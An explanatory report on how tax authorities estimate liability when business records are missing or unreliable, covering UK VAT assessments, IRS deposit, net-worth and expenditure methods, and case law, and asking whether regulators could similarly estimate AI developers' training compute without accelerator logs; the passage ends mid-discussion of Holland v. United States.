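# Best-judgment tax assessment when business records are missing, and whether the method could set a compute figure for AI developers

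## What a best-judgment assessment is, and why the question arises for AI compute

A best-judgment assessment is a tax bill that the tax authority estimates from the evidence it has, because the taxpayer's return or records are missing or unreliable. Thuronyi (1996), in *Presumptive Taxation*, a chapter of an International Monetary Fund handbook on drafting tax laws, describes such estimates as a universal feature of tax procedure. Missing records can also be a problem in regulating artificial intelligence, because some laws now impose duties according to how much computation a developer used to train a model.

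Suppose a café owner has lost last year's till records. She declared takings of £180,000 on her returns for value added tax (VAT), the sales tax that British businesses collect from customers and pass on to HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC). Her replacement till recorded £20,000 in its first full month. An HMRC officer who treats that month as typical estimates takings of £240,000 for the year, which is £60,000 more than she declared. If every sale carried VAT at 20 per cent, one-sixth of that difference is tax, and the officer can bill her for £10,000.

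The officer may do this even though nobody knows the true figure, but he needs evidence to work from, here a month of till readings. He cannot choose a number just because it sounds right for a café. Once he has issued the bill, the owner must show that it is wrong. She might prove that the month was August, that the café is on a seafront, and that her suppliers delivered half as much milk in January. If she can only argue that the officer guessed, she will probably lose.

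The facts are similar in *Parvaiz Akhtar v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), a decision of the First-tier Tribunal, which hears most first appeals on tax in the UK. Mr Akhtar ran a small shop selling alcohol, groceries and cigarettes. His till had no journal roll, the paper strip that lists every sale, and his accountant estimated the sales on the VAT returns by adding 20 to 30 per cent to the cost of purchases. HMRC asked him to start keeping rolls. When officers returned, they found only "z-readings", the totals that a till prints at the end of a day. The officer chose September 2022, the month with the most complete readings, and filled the gap after the 16th with 15 undated readings. She then calculated how far the till's figures exceeded the declared sales and applied the same uplift to every period back to December 2019. The bill came to £29,199.19. Mr Akhtar offered several explanations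 but almost no documents, and the tribunal dismissed his appeal.

Owners sometimes get a figure reduced. In *Whitfield* (2016), the First-tier Tribunal partly allowed an appeal by a taxpayer who ran a café, though the dispute was about how much of the food carried VAT and did not involve lost records.

### The power in section 73(1)

Section 73(1) of the Value Added Tax Act 1994 gives HMRC the power to issue such bills. It applies when a person has failed to make a return, has failed "to keep any documents and afford the facilities necessary to verify such returns", or has made returns that appear to HMRC incomplete or incorrect. HMRC may then assess the tax owed "to the best of their judgment" and notify the person. According to *VAEC2940*, a page of HMRC's internal manual, officers use this assessing power more than any other.

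Under that wording, HMRC estimates "the amount of VAT due", meaning the particular trader's real liability, even though that figure can't be known exactly. In the third situation, the returns need only *appear* wrong to HMRC. The subsection doesn't mention why documents are missing, so HMRC has the same power to estimate whether a trader burned her till rolls or never bought any.

According to the summary in HMRC's *VAEC1420*, a best-judgment assessment must be reasonable and not arbitrary, and the officer must have some material to base it on. The same page records a principle from the leading case, *Van Boeckel* (1980), that HMRC should not have to do the taxpayer's work for him.

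Under section 73(9), the assessed sum immediately counts as VAT due, and HMRC may recover it, subject to the trader's right of appeal and unless HMRC withdraws or reduces it. HMRC must make the assessment within two years of the end of the accounting period or within one year of learning the facts that justify it, whichever is later, and a separate section sets an outer limit. Section 73(7) applies the same standard to goods. If a trader has taken delivery of stock and cannot prove that he still has it, exported it or lost it, HMRC may assess the VAT that would have been chargeable had he sold it.

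Other countries draft the power differently. Thuronyi reports that Israel requires only reasonable grounds for believing that a return is incorrect. India requires the tax officer to make a best-judgment assessment when the taxpayer has filed no return or produced no information, and permits one when the accounts are incomplete. In the United States, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) relies on general powers that the courts have defined in more detail. The Journal of Accountancy's *Underreported Income* (2002) describes a typical case, in which the owners of a restaurant and bar had banked several million dollars more than the taxable income they reported. Their books did not show where the money came from, so the IRS reconstructed their income from the deposits, and an appeals court upheld the result.

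### Three things it is easily confused with

In this report, a *presumptive tax* is a tax set by a general formula for a class of businesses. Thuronyi also counts best-judgment assessments, as the rebuttable kind of presumption, but the narrower sense is more useful here because the two work so differently. A turnover tax is the plainest example. Wen (2023), in *How to Design a Presumptive Income Tax for Micro and Small Enterprises*, calls such taxes prevalent in developing countries, where they can spare very small firms the cost of full accounts. If the rate is 2 per cent, a café with £100,000 of sales owes £2,000, even if it proves that it made a loss. *The design of presumptive tax regimes*, an OECD working paper, uses the term "alternative indicators" for the easily observed measures that the legislator substitutes for income that is hard to measure. In a best-judgment assessment, the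 authority estimates the income itself, and better evidence of that income replaces the estimate.

The distinction is sometimes unclear. Thuronyi describes the French *forfait*, under which a small trader and an inspector negotiated an income figure to cover two years. The trader could choose ordinary accounting instead, but an agreed figure applied regardless of what he actually earned.

A *penalty* punishes conduct, and HMRC charges it on top of the tax. In *The Great British Takeaway Limited v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2022), the First-tier Tribunal confirmed both a best-judgment assessment and a penalty against a fish and chip shop that had suppressed its takings. Tax Adviser's *Investigating underpaid VAT* (2023) gives the assessment as £109,157 and the penalty, for deliberate behaviour, as £49,666. The law allowed a penalty of between 35 and 70 per cent of the tax, and the company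 earned 70 of a possible 100 points of mitigation for its cooperation, which reduced the rate to 45.5 per cent. None of these steps estimates the shop's sales. The same missing documents can lead to both an assessment and a penalty. In the First-tier Tribunal's *Conditionaire Energy Savers Ltd & Anor v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2023), a company that had not kept the documents needed to verify its returns faced best-judgment assessments and a penalty for deliberate and concealed behaviour.

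Section 73(8) is the one place where Parliament allowed the estimate to include something like a punishment. If a trader files no return, pays the resulting assessment, still sends no proper return, and then fails to file for a later period as well, HMRC may set the later figure higher than it would otherwise have thought appropriate. The apparent purpose is to stop traders from treating a low estimate as a substitute for filing. This exception is narrow, but it shows that a legislature can allow a higher estimate for a repeat defaulter if it does so expressly.

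An *adverse inference* is a conclusion that a court draws against a party who has destroyed or withheld evidence. Suppose the café's lease ties the rent to takings, the landlord sues for underpaid rent, and the owner shreds her till rolls after the claim arrives. A judge may infer from her conduct that the rolls would have helped the landlord. By itself, that inference shows only that takings were probably higher than she admits, and the landlord still has to establish by how much. HMRC needs no such finding of misconduct to make a best-judgment assessment. In *Juman v The Board of Inland Revenue* (1982), a fire had destroyed most of the accounting books at the taxpayer's company. Trinidad and Tobago's Tax Appeal Board still left the onus of proof on him, although it accepted that the duty to bring forward evidence could shift in some circumstances.

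### Why tax law accepts estimates

An estimate made without records is almost certain to be wrong by some amount, and judges have said so. The classic defence of such estimates is in the High Court of Australia's *Trautwein v. Federal Commissioner of Taxation* (1936). Theodore Trautwein, who had interests in several hotels, had kept no proper books. His own accountants found that his wealth had grown over seven years by far more than he could account for, and the commissioner treated £112,354 of the growth as income. Nobody could tell which year any of it belonged to, so the commissioner divided it by seven and added about £16,050 to each year, although the income could not really have been spread so evenly. The court held that this inaccuracy did not make the assessments invalid.

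Chief Justice Latham reasoned that if tax depended on records, a taxpayer could escape it by the "simple and relatively unskilled method of losing either his memory or his books". He saw every reason to assume that the legislature had not meant to allow this. His argument is about incentives, and it holds whether or not the particular taxpayer is honest. Thuronyi adds that the prospect of a higher bill without accounts gives people a reason to keep them.

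The other reason is that the taxpayer knows more about the sales than the officer, who was not there when they took place. In *Bi-Flex Caribbean Ltd v Board of Inland Revenue* (1990), the Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for several Commonwealth countries, said that the facts are "peculiarly within the knowledge of the taxpayer". In *Kingsley Douglas v HMRC* (2021), a case about three newsagents' shops without till rolls, the Upper Tribunal endorsed an older statement that a taxpayer should have no difficulty in proving an assessment wrong, because "the facts and figures are known to him".

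That second reason is weaker than it looks in the cases where it is most needed. A shopkeeper whose books really have burned may not know the figures any better than the officer does, and Trautwein himself could not say when he had earned the money. The shopkeeper probably does have better access to the remaining evidence, because he knows who supplied him, who worked for him, which months were slow, and whom to ask for copies. For the honest victim of a fire, then, the justification rests mainly on the incentive argument, which accepts an occasional unfair bill so that people don't gain by burning their records on purpose. Whether such bills are acceptable depends a good deal on how large the errors are and how easily the taxpayer can correct them.

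Thuronyi also notes that careful reconstruction takes so much labour that an authority can handle relatively few cases. Some authorities instead issue deliberately crude figures to frighten people into filing. He reports that tax administrations in some countries have relied too heavily on the power, which creates a risk of corruption, and recommends that supervisors monitor its use.

### The same problem with computation

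Developers train large AI models on *accelerators*, chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs) built for the calculations used to train and run models. Training consists of an enormous number of simple arithmetic steps, such as additions and multiplications, on numbers in floating-point format. Each step is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A model's *training compute* is the total number of FLOP used to train it. Whether that total includes failed runs or later fine-tuning, for example, depends on the rule being applied.

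An accelerator has a theoretical peak speed, and no real job reaches it, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. *Utilisation* is the share of the peak that a job achieves. With these terms the basic sum is short:

training compute = number of accelerators × peak speed × utilisation × running time

Some invented but plausible figures show how total compute changes with utilisation. If 10,000 accelerators, each with a peak of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, run for 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds) at 40 per cent utilisation, they perform about 1.04 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. At 30 per cent utilisation, the total is about 7.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

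An *accelerator log* records when a chip worked, how hard and, if the system tracked it, on what job. It corresponds to the café's till roll. A developer or an inspector can add up the total compute from good logs. An outsider without them may know how many chips the developer bought, but not how long they ran, how close to their peak, or whether they were training the model in question, training another, or answering customers' queries. The regulator is then in a position somewhat like HMRC's when a trader cannot account for his stock, except that a crate of wine can be sold only once, while a chip can work for years or never be used.

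The gap matters because some laws, including the European Union's AI Act, set a *compute threshold*, an amount of training compute above which the law presumes something about a model or imposes duties on its developer. In the invented example, a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would fall between the two totals, so whether it applied would depend on a ten-point difference in a utilisation rate that nobody recorded.

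Suppose a regulator has established that a developer's logs are unusable. Latham's worry applies here too, because a developer close to a threshold would have little reason to keep logs if the regulator could not set a figure without them. It is much less obvious that the remedy also applies. A tax officer who estimates a café's sales has statutory authority, established methods, comparable businesses to look at, and a large body of case law on when the estimate stands. Could a regulator estimate training compute in the same way, and require the developer to disprove the figure?

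## Deciding that the records cannot be relied on

Before a tax officer estimates a café's takings, he has to decide that he can't work them out from the café's own records. If the till rolls are sound, he can add them up. To decide, he asks for the records, works out what is wrong with them, and looks for a specific discrepancy. He then chooses between filling a gap in the account and replacing all of it.

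### Asking, sorting and finding a discrepancy

The officer asks first because "no records" can mean several things. Under the IRS's *Examination of Income* (2025), the part of the agency's manual for examiners of small businesses, an examiner who finds no books should ask whether any ever existed and whether there are books for the year before or after. If someone destroyed the books, the examiner should find out who, when and why.

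The records may be missing, as after a fire, or incomplete, as when a year of till rolls lacks one month. They may contradict other evidence, such as bank statements, or the trader may refuse to hand them over. One business can have several of these problems at once. Judge Soper (1950), in *Burka et al. v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*, described a fast-growing laundry in Washington whose partners paid small bills in cash. Staff noted some of the payments on the backs of sales sheets, but the notes covered only five of the first ten months of 1944. The partners failed to produce the books and vouchers they did have, or their accountant's worksheets, and gave no satisfactory explanation. The court held that the tax commissioner could use the best procedure available in the circumstances.

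The officer also needs a reason to think the declared figure is wrong. In *Power of assessment*, its guidance for British VAT officers, HMRC asks them to be satisfied that the declared tax is incorrect or incomplete, though they need not investigate exhaustively. If the business can't or won't supply more information, officers may assess on what they have. The IRS lists typical warning signs, including spending that exceeds all known income, unexplained bank deposits, and wealth that grows faster than reported income could explain.

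When two records disagree, the officer still has to find out which one is wrong. The IRS cites *Portillo v. Commissioner* (1991) as a warning to its examiners. In that case, a customer reported paying a taxpayer more than the taxpayer had declared. The taxpayer admitted to some of the extra income, and the customer could eventually document only that part. The IRS had assumed that the customer's form was right and the tax return was false, and an appeals court called the resulting bill arbitrary because the IRS should have investigated.

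Even a striking discrepancy may have an innocent explanation. Taxation's *No evidence to challenge taxpayer's explanations* (2022) describes the case of Quality Convenience Store, a general store where staff had opened the till without recording a sale 22,850 times in a year, about 63 times a day. The First-tier Tribunal agreed that HMRC had acted rationally in issuing assessments. But HMRC had little evidence to counter the owner's explanations, and the judge found her a credible witness.

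### Filling a gap or replacing the account

After finding a discrepancy, the examiner must decide how much of the records to reject. The IRS prefers examiners to start with items that they can prove directly. An insurance agent who works for a handful of companies has few possible sources of undeclared income, so the examiner can trace each one. Tracing is impractical for a grocery store with thousands of small sales, so the examiner is more likely to need an indirect method, which infers income from something other than recorded sales. The examiner must still try to reconcile any existing books with the return. The owner can't rule out an indirect method just by handing over the books.

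A fault in one period does not automatically discredit the records for other periods. HMRC's *Discovery*, a page of its manual on enquiries into tax returns, covers the "presumption of continuity", the inference that omissions found in one year probably occurred in other years. If officers find a single omission and the taxpayer explains it reasonably, they cannot add income to other years on that basis alone. If they have proved omissions that nobody can explain, and the business and the owner's way of life have not changed, they can probably argue for similar additions in other years. They still need evidence for those years beyond the presumption itself.

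An officer may also accept part of a doubtful account and reject the rest. The laundry's accountant calculated that the partners had spent $12,463.93 in cash without recording it properly, and that this money must have come from unrecorded takings. The total included $5,000 that he had guessed for the months without notes and later withdrew. The commissioner added the full $12,463.93 to the partners' income but refused to deduct it as a business expense, since they might have taken some of it for themselves. Soper explained that the deduction rested on estimates that no voucher supported. This looks one-sided, because the same weak figure raised the partners' income but not their expenses. It is easier to defend if only the partners could have shown where the money went.

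### What the law requires before an estimate

The Journal of Accountancy describes how several provisions combine to give the IRS its power in the United States. Section 6001 of the Internal Revenue Code requires taxpayers to keep adequate records. If a taxpayer has not regularly used any method of accounting, or has used one that does not clearly reflect income, Section 446(b) lets the IRS compute the income by a method that does. Neither section mentions indirect methods, such as those based on bank deposits or growth in wealth. The IRS acknowledges that no statute or regulation specifically authorises these methods and that its authority to use them comes from case law.

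Section 7602(e), which Congress added in 1998, limits that authority. The IRS may not use "financial status or economic reality examination techniques" to look for unreported income unless it already has a reasonable indication that such income is likely. An examiner can get that indication from simpler checks that the IRS does not count as restricted techniques. He can compare bank deposits with declared income, or compare the owner's reported income with a rough budget based on national statistics for living costs. He may ask what the owner actually spends and build a full reconstruction only after these checks show a discrepancy that nobody can explain. Before he begins the reconstruction, he should write down his reasons, including why he chose the method.

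A fire alone may not satisfy section 7602(e). The IRS accepts that missing books can support an indirect method, alone or with other circumstances, but it also expects the examiner to have established a reasonable likelihood of unreported income. When an honest trader's books burn, the fire explains why they are missing but isn't evidence that she declared too little. On a strict reading, the examiner would need other evidence, such as deposits that exceed her declared income.

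India makes the rejection of accounts a separate legal step. Under section 145(3) of the Income-tax Act 1961, the assessing officer may set the accounts aside if he is not satisfied that they are correct and complete, or if the taxpayer has not regularly followed a permitted method of accounting or has not applied the official standards for computing income. He then follows section 144, considering all the relevant material he has gathered, giving the taxpayer a hearing, and assessing the income to the best of his judgment. Section 144 also applies directly to people who file no return or ignore certain notices. The Income-tax Act 2025 replaced the 1961 Act on 1 April 2026 and carries over the rules on accounts in section 276 and those on best judgment in section 271, but the older Act still governs earlier years.

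In Germany, section 158 of the Abgabenordnung, the general tax code, requires the authority to base the tax on books that comply with the record-keeping rules. The books lose that protection to the extent that the circumstances give reason to doubt their accuracy or the business fails to supply electronic data through the prescribed digital interfaces. Section 162 requires the authority to estimate whatever it cannot determine or calculate, and expressly covers a taxpayer who cannot produce books that he had a duty to keep. Both sections use the words "to the extent" (*soweit*), which matter for the choice between filling a gap and replacing the whole account. A defective cash book allows the authority to estimate cash sales, but does not by itself allow the authority to ignore a sound payroll.

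The countries differ most in how they treat a trader whose books are missing but whose returns look plausible. The German authority must estimate whatever it can no longer work out. HMRC may estimate under section 73(1) simply because the trader failed to keep the documents needed to verify a return, although under its guidance officers should also be satisfied that the declared tax is wrong. An Indian officer may estimate if he is not satisfied that the accounts are complete. An American trader probably has the most protection at this stage.

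### Does the officer need two pieces of evidence?

According to Tax Adviser, HMRC's manual suggests that officers should have two separate pieces of evidence that a business has under-declared its sales. In the magazine's hypothetical example, an officer visits a restaurant just before closing time and finds £1,000 on the till, although the restaurant has not declared more than £700 for any day in the past four years. The officer has also bought meals there on other days, and some of those meals are missing from the accounts. Either fact alone might have an explanation, such as an unusually busy night or a careless waiter, but it is harder to explain both.

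HMRC's wording is weaker than that. The magazine quotes a page of HMRC's *Power of assessment* about calculating the tax owed. The passage states a preference for assessments in which a second method confirms the first, but it does not set a minimum amount of evidence for rejecting the records. In *Majid & Partners*, an example in *Power of assessment*, the officer relied on the till alone. The trader argued that the officer should have used another method, and the tribunal rejected the argument.

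The advice is still sensible, as long as the second piece of evidence could have contradicted the first. Two readings from the same till may share a fault, but the officer knows that a test purchase took place. A test purchase can also help the trader. Ross Martin, a tax information service, summarises a case in which HMRC sent people into several shops to place orders. The First-tier Tribunal found that staff had put the orders through the till and had not left it open. It also found serious faults in HMRC's calculations and held that the assessments were not made to best judgment.

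### When nobody is to blame for the loss

In October 1970 a fire destroyed the records of a restaurant, lounge and liquor store in New Mexico, and nearly all those of a related motel. The state's tax commissioner accepted that the fire was an accident, but his auditor still reconstructed the two companies' receipts from January 1968 to March 1971. The auditor used sample months and the bank's microfilm of the companies' deposits, and left out any transfers he could identify between accounts. The companies argued that a fire should not expose them to such an inaccurate method.

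In *Torridge Corp. v. Commissioner of Revenue* (1972), Judge Hendley rejected the argument. He read the commissioner's power to examine records as including the power to reconstruct them, and held that "the non-existence of records, for whatever reasons, is the pertinent fact". The motel's books for 1970 had survived and matched its returns, but he refused to presume that the burnt books would have matched too.

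The commissioner had also assessed 1966 and 1967, and the companies won on those years. The auditor had not looked at any deposits or sample months for them. He had applied a rate of under-reporting from the later period to the receipts the companies had declared, even though the audit showed three different rates for parts of that period and no average. Hendley found no basis for these assessments. The commissioner could estimate because of the fire, but he still needed evidence for each year he assessed.

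Judge Sutin dissented. The commissioner had admitted that the books were adequate before the fire, and he had not inspected them in all the years he could have. In Sutin's view, the statute did not allow this kind of assessment against taxpayers who had done everything the law asked, and the commissioner should have had to prove their returns wrong. Sutin had a fair point about who should bear the consequences of a delayed audit. His argument is less convincing as a case against any estimate, because it would bind the commissioner to the returns whenever good books burned, even if bank deposits suggested much higher sales. I think the majority's rule needs the limit it applied to 1966 and 1967, because otherwise a taxpayer who lost records by accident could be assessed for almost any amount.

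The officials themselves may have lost the records. In *Ricardo S. Santos vs. Hon. Mariano Nable, etc., et al* (Justice Dizon, 1961), a cinema owner in the Philippines appealed against an amusement tax bill. A revenue agent had taken his books, counted the tickets sold at each price, and calculated tax of ₱14,233.04, of which the owner had paid ₱10,841.00. When the owner asked to see the books to challenge the count, the tax bureau could not find them. The bill was not an estimate made without records, since the agent had used the books before they disappeared. The Supreme Court accepted that the owner still had to prove the bill wrong, but it would not uphold the bill when the bureau had lost his best means of doing so. It sent the case back so that he could try again with other evidence of what the books contained.

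An innocent explanation therefore does not remove the power to estimate, though it can affect a penalty and, in some courts, what the taxpayer must later prove. German law is consistent with this, since section 162 applies when a taxpayer *cannot* produce his books, whatever the reason. In the laundry case, Soper did mention the partners' failure to explain their missing papers, but alongside the poor state of the records they had kept.

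### Three missing weeks

Suppose the café's till file is complete except for three weeks in March. The officer should first check whether the till kept a running total during the gap. In *Majid*, the numbering of the daily till totals showed that some were missing, and the officer used the till's running grand total to work out the sales between surviving readings. If the café's grand total was £412,300 just before the gap and £426,100 just after it, the till recorded £13,800 in between. If the owner declared £13,800 for those weeks, she owes nothing more. If she declared £9,000, she left out £4,800, of which one-sixth, or £800, is VAT at the standard rate.

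If the till kept no running total, the officer has to estimate the missing weeks from the weeks on either side, allowing for holidays or closures. In either case he has reason to fill the gap but, so far, no reason to reject the other 49 weeks. That could change if card payments in a seemingly complete week exceed the till's total for that week, or if he finds what the IRS calls a "zapper", a program that deletes selected sales from electronic records. With a zapper, even records with no gaps may be false. If a developer's accelerator logs were missing three weeks, the first question would likewise be whether any other meter or counter ran throughout.

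### Complete books with an impossible margin

A wine merchant, by contrast, has a voucher for every entry. He bought stock for £60,000, priced every bottle at 50 per cent above cost, and ended the year with as much stock as he had at the start. His recorded sales are only £57,000. At his prices, wine sold for £57,000 cost him £38,000, so wine that cost £22,000 is unaccounted for.

The merchant's own figures cannot all be true, which is stronger evidence than a low margin would be. A low margin might only mean that he had held a sale or paid too much for his stock. Tax Adviser gives a similar real example, a kebab shop whose returns showed 40 per cent of its sales as zero-rated, meaning taxable at a VAT rate of nil. The officer could tell from the menu alone that this share was wrong, because the only zero-rated item was a milkshake. The owner and the officer eventually agreed on 2 per cent.

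All four countries' laws would probably let an officer set aside the wine merchant's sales figure, even if his books are neat. The right replacement is less clear. The merchant may have sold the missing wine without recording it, in which case he left out £33,000 of sales. Thieves may have taken it. Or he may never have bought it, and have used false invoices to claim back VAT he had not paid. In that case the sales figure is right and the purchases are wrong, and an officer who adds 50 per cent to the recorded purchases will estimate sales of £90,000, of which £33,000 never took place. The officer should therefore check the invoices with the suppliers before using them to estimate anything.

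## Estimating income from deposits, spending and wealth

The IRS's *Methods of Proof* (2024), the part of its manual for agents who investigate tax crimes, starts from the premise that a person can only spend money, deposit it or hoard it. An examiner who can't trust a café's till can therefore add up what the owner paid into the bank (the bank-deposits method), what she spent (the expenditures method) or how much her wealth grew (the net-worth method). After he subtracts loans, gifts and anything else that was not taxable income, the remainder should be her income.

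Suppose the owner of an American café declared sales of $300,000 and costs of $230,000, for a profit of $70,000. Her sales records are missing, and the examiner has good reason to think she sold more than she declared.

### Bank deposits

When someone runs a business and regularly deposits money in the bank, most of that money probably came from the business. In *Gleckman v. United States* (1935), the classic case, a federal appeals court said that a deposit alone would not prove that anyone owed tax, but that the situation was quite different if a man had a lucrative business and was "constantly, day by day and month by month, receiving moneys" and banking them.

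According to the Department of Justice's *Criminal Tax Manual* (2001), prosecutors who use this method must show that the taxpayer had a business or other source of income and made regular deposits into accounts he controlled. They must also show that investigators searched the accounts for money that was not income, and that the unidentified deposits look like income. A seaside café's deposits, for example, should rise in summer. Gleckman's prosecution succeeded even though investigators never identified the sources of most of his deposits.

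The basic sum is:

receipts = total deposits − deposits that are not income + takings spent or kept as cash

The examiner then subtracts business costs to find the income. He needs statements for every account the owner controls, including personal ones, and usually for the accounts of her spouse and dependent children. He also needs deposit slips, cheques and loan papers.

The café owner's accounts show deposits of $420,000. The examiner finds that $60,000 of this came from transfers between her own accounts, $20,000 from a bank loan, and $20,000 from a gift from her aunt, which leaves $320,000.

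The examiner still has to find the takings that she never banked. Her accounts held $30,000 at the start of the year and $65,000 at the end, so given her deposits, $385,000 must have gone out. Of that, $60,000 went on the transfers, $75,000 on a plot of land and $38,000 on household bills, which leaves $212,000 for business costs. She claimed $230,000 of costs on her return, so he infers that she paid the other $18,000 in cash. She also spent $12,000 in cash on groceries and other household items. Unless she can show that the $30,000 she spent in cash came from somewhere else, he treats it as takings.

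| | Amount |
|---|---:|
| Total deposits | $420,000 |
| Less transfers, loan and gift | −$100,000 |
| Plus takings spent in cash | +$30,000 |
| **Receipts** | **$350,000** |
| Less business costs | −$230,000 |
| **Income** | **$120,000** |

The result is $50,000 more than she declared. It would be the same if she said she had invented the $18,000 of cash costs. Her receipts would fall to $332,000 and her costs to $212,000, leaving her income at $120,000. The IRS counts this as an advantage of the method, because the examiner catches inflated costs without having to check each one.

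Most challenges to a bank-deposits calculation dispute how the examiner classified particular deposits. The examiner may have mistaken a loan for sales, or counted the same money twice. The Department of Justice gives the example of a man who earns $25,000, including $10,000 in cash, and banks all of it. During the year he also withdraws $7,000 in cash and redeposits it, so his deposits total $32,000. Unless investigators can show that he used the withdrawn cash for something else, they must subtract it from his total deposits, up to the amount he deposited in cash.

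Investigators rarely identify every deposit. In *United States v. Stone* (1985), the IRS examined a doctor's accounts by choosing 12 large deposits, one for every other month over two years, and asking the bank for a copy of every cheque in them. Agents verified only a small portion of the cheques, but almost all of those were payments for medical services. This is decent evidence about the rest of his large deposits, but weaker evidence about the small ones, which might have come from other sources.

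An examiner should also compare deposits with declared sales month by month. A trader whose deposits exceed her declared sales by the autumn can make the totals for the year agree by keeping her takings out of the bank until December.

The IRS recommends the method for people who bank their takings regularly and pay most of their costs by cheque or card. It warns examiners not to choose the method automatically, since a business that handles a lot of cash may leave too few bank records. If the café owner had spent another $40,000 of takings on holidays without the examiner finding out, the estimate would be $40,000 too low.

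### Net worth

With the net-worth method, the examiner measures how much the owner's wealth grew, without looking at individual sales. If it grew by more than her declared income and any gifts can explain, he infers that the difference is undeclared income. The commissioner relied on the same inference in *Trautwein*, the Australian case about the hotel owner without books.

Net worth is what a person owns minus what she owes. The examiner compares it at the start and end of the year:

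income = increase in net worth + living costs − gifts and other untaxed receipts

He adds living costs because the owner earned that money too, even though she has spent it. He also adds other spending she could not deduct from her taxable income, such as income tax. He doesn't subtract the café's ordinary running costs, because she had already paid them out of her takings before she could save or spend the rest.

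| | Start of year | End of year |
|---|---:|---:|
| House, at cost | $240,000 | $240,000 |
| Land, at cost | $0 | $75,000 |
| Bank balances | $30,000 | $65,000 |
| Mortgage | −$150,000 | −$150,000 |
| Bank loan | $0 | −$20,000 |
| **Net worth** | **$120,000** | **$210,000** |

Her net worth rose by $90,000. Adding living costs of $50,000 and subtracting the aunt's gift of $20,000 gives an income of $120,000, the same as before. The bank loan needs no separate deduction, because the debt already reduces her net worth at the end of the year.

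The examiner records the house at the price the taxpayer paid. If its market price has since risen by $30,000, she has not received any money from the rise, so counting it would overstate her income. A similar error can occur when traders list unsold stock at its selling price. If they hold more stock at the end of the year than at the start, the examiner will count some profit they haven't yet made as income.

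The method takes a great deal of work, because overlooking an asset or debt can make the estimate wrong. The IRS cites *United States v. Mastropieri* (1982) as an example of thoroughness. The agent in that case canvassed 47 banks, 71 brokerage firms and 13 lenders, searched property records in several counties, and interviewed the suspect's friends and relatives.

For civil examinations, the IRS generally recommends the method when the books are missing, inadequate or withheld, when the examination covers at least two years, and when the taxpayer's assets and debts have changed a lot. It is the agency's only formal indirect method that an examiner needs a manager's agreement to use, unless criminal investigators have requested it.

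### The cash in the safe

Suppose the café owner had $40,000 in cash in a safe at home on 1 January. She had saved it over many years and paid tax on it as she earned it. During the year she deposited all of it in the bank, and the examiner never learned about the savings.

Her net worth at the start was therefore $160,000, not $120,000. It rose by $50,000, so her income was $50,000 plus $50,000 minus $20,000, or $80,000. She failed to declare $10,000, but the examiner's estimate is $50,000. By overlooking about 13 per cent of her assets, he made her undeclared income look five times as large as it was. Every dollar of opening cash that he misses and she uses during the year adds a dollar to his estimate. If the safe had held $50,000, she would have declared the right amount, and he would still estimate her undeclared income at $50,000.

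The bank-deposits calculation would not have revealed the error, because the $40,000 is among the deposits he treated as takings. It also gives $120,000, when the right answer is $80,000. If two methods disagree, the examiner knows that he has missed or misclassified something, but they can agree and still both be wrong if they include the same old savings.

The hoard matters only because she used it. If the $40,000 had stayed in the safe all year, he would have left it out of both the opening and closing figures, and the increase would have been correct. He would have made the opposite mistake, estimating too little, if she had put $40,000 of this year's takings into the safe and he had missed it in December.

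Cash is hard to trace, so the IRS wants examiners to ask about it in the first interview. Once an owner has said how much she had, she will find it hard to claim a larger sum later. If she is vague, the examiner can ask whether it was over or under $10,000 and narrow the range from there. For a large hoard, the examiner should ask how she built it up, where she kept it, in what denominations, and who else knew about it.

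The examiner can then compare the taxpayer's answers with her behavior. People with a lot of cash saved don't usually borrow at high interest or fall behind on their bills. Frugality is harder to interpret, because someone who lived very cheaply may have had no savings or may have built them up that way. The IRS tells examiners that thrift alone doesn't disprove a cash hoard.

Criminal investigators can sometimes calculate the most cash a person could have had. In an example from the IRS, a man had $105,000 available over six years and spent $50,000 on living costs, so he could have saved at most $55,000. He used $52,000 of that to acquire assets investigators had already found, which left no more than $3,000 in cash from those years. He might also have had older savings, so investigators like to start from a date when they know how much cash the person had, such as just after a bankruptcy.

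### Spending

Some people spend undeclared income as fast as they make it. Their net worth hardly changes, but they take expensive holidays and eat in good restaurants. The expenditures method suits such cases because it measures what the person spent. The examiner adds up the spending and treats any part that declared income, loans, gifts and savings can't account for as undeclared income.

Civil examiners at the IRS use a version called the source and application of funds, which compares all the owner's uses of money during the year with all known sources of it. The café owner used $230,000 for business costs, $50,000 for living, $75,000 for land and $35,000 to increase her bank balances, a total of $390,000. Her known sources were declared sales of $300,000, the loan of $20,000 and the gift of $20,000, a total of $340,000, which is $50,000 less than she used.

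This calculation agrees with the net-worth result because it rearranges almost the same figures. The IRS tells its criminal investigators to submit both, and believes that doing so substantially strengthens the case for prosecution. The second calculation may help the trial lawyer explain the case more clearly to a jury, but it adds little evidence, because the owner's forgotten safe would distort both results by the same amount.

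For the same reason, investigators need to know what the person had at the start. The Department of Justice requires prosecutors to show that the spending did not come from cash on hand or from selling things the taxpayer already owned. Prosecutors must also avoid counting a withdrawal and the purchases it paid for as separate spending. In *United States v. Caserta* (1952), an appeals court imagined a man who cashed a $500 cheque and, on the same day, bought an overcoat and a suit for $100 each. He spent at most $500, but an agent who counted both the cheque and the clothes would reach $700.

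The IRS recommends the method when an owner's deductions and other spending look out of proportion to her income, when some of her cash never passes through a bank, or when she pays business costs from her takings. Many cafés fit that description. The examiner still has to find the spending, which a careful owner can hide. In that case, the IRS suggests estimating income from the business itself, by applying a markup to its purchases or a price to the quantity it sold.

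### Holland v. United States

The best-known American dispute about a cash hoard is *Holland v. United States* (1954), in which a married couple who owned a hotel appealed to the Supreme Court against their convictions for evading income tax. The government calculated that their net worth had risen by $32,000 in 1948, when they reported taxable income of only $10,211. The Hollands replied that the government had left out of their opening net worth $104,000 in currency that they had saved before 1933. If even a quarter of that money had existed and they had spent it in 1948, it would have accounted for most of the increase.

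The government had no direct evidence that the money did not exist. It showed that the couple had gone through hardship between 1926 and 1940, which people with $104,000 in cash were unlikely to endure. They had paid for hotel improvements and other assets in instalments, as if from current earnings. Their tax returns, which went back to 1913, showed too little income for them to have saved much. The Court found this evidence sufficient and upheld the convictions. In *Friedberg*, decided the same day, the defendant claimed an opening hoard of far more than $60,000, and the government again had no direct evidence against the claim.

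The U.S. Supreme Court nevertheless called the net-worth method "so fraught with danger for the innocent" that courts had to scrutinise its use closely. It required the government to do three things.

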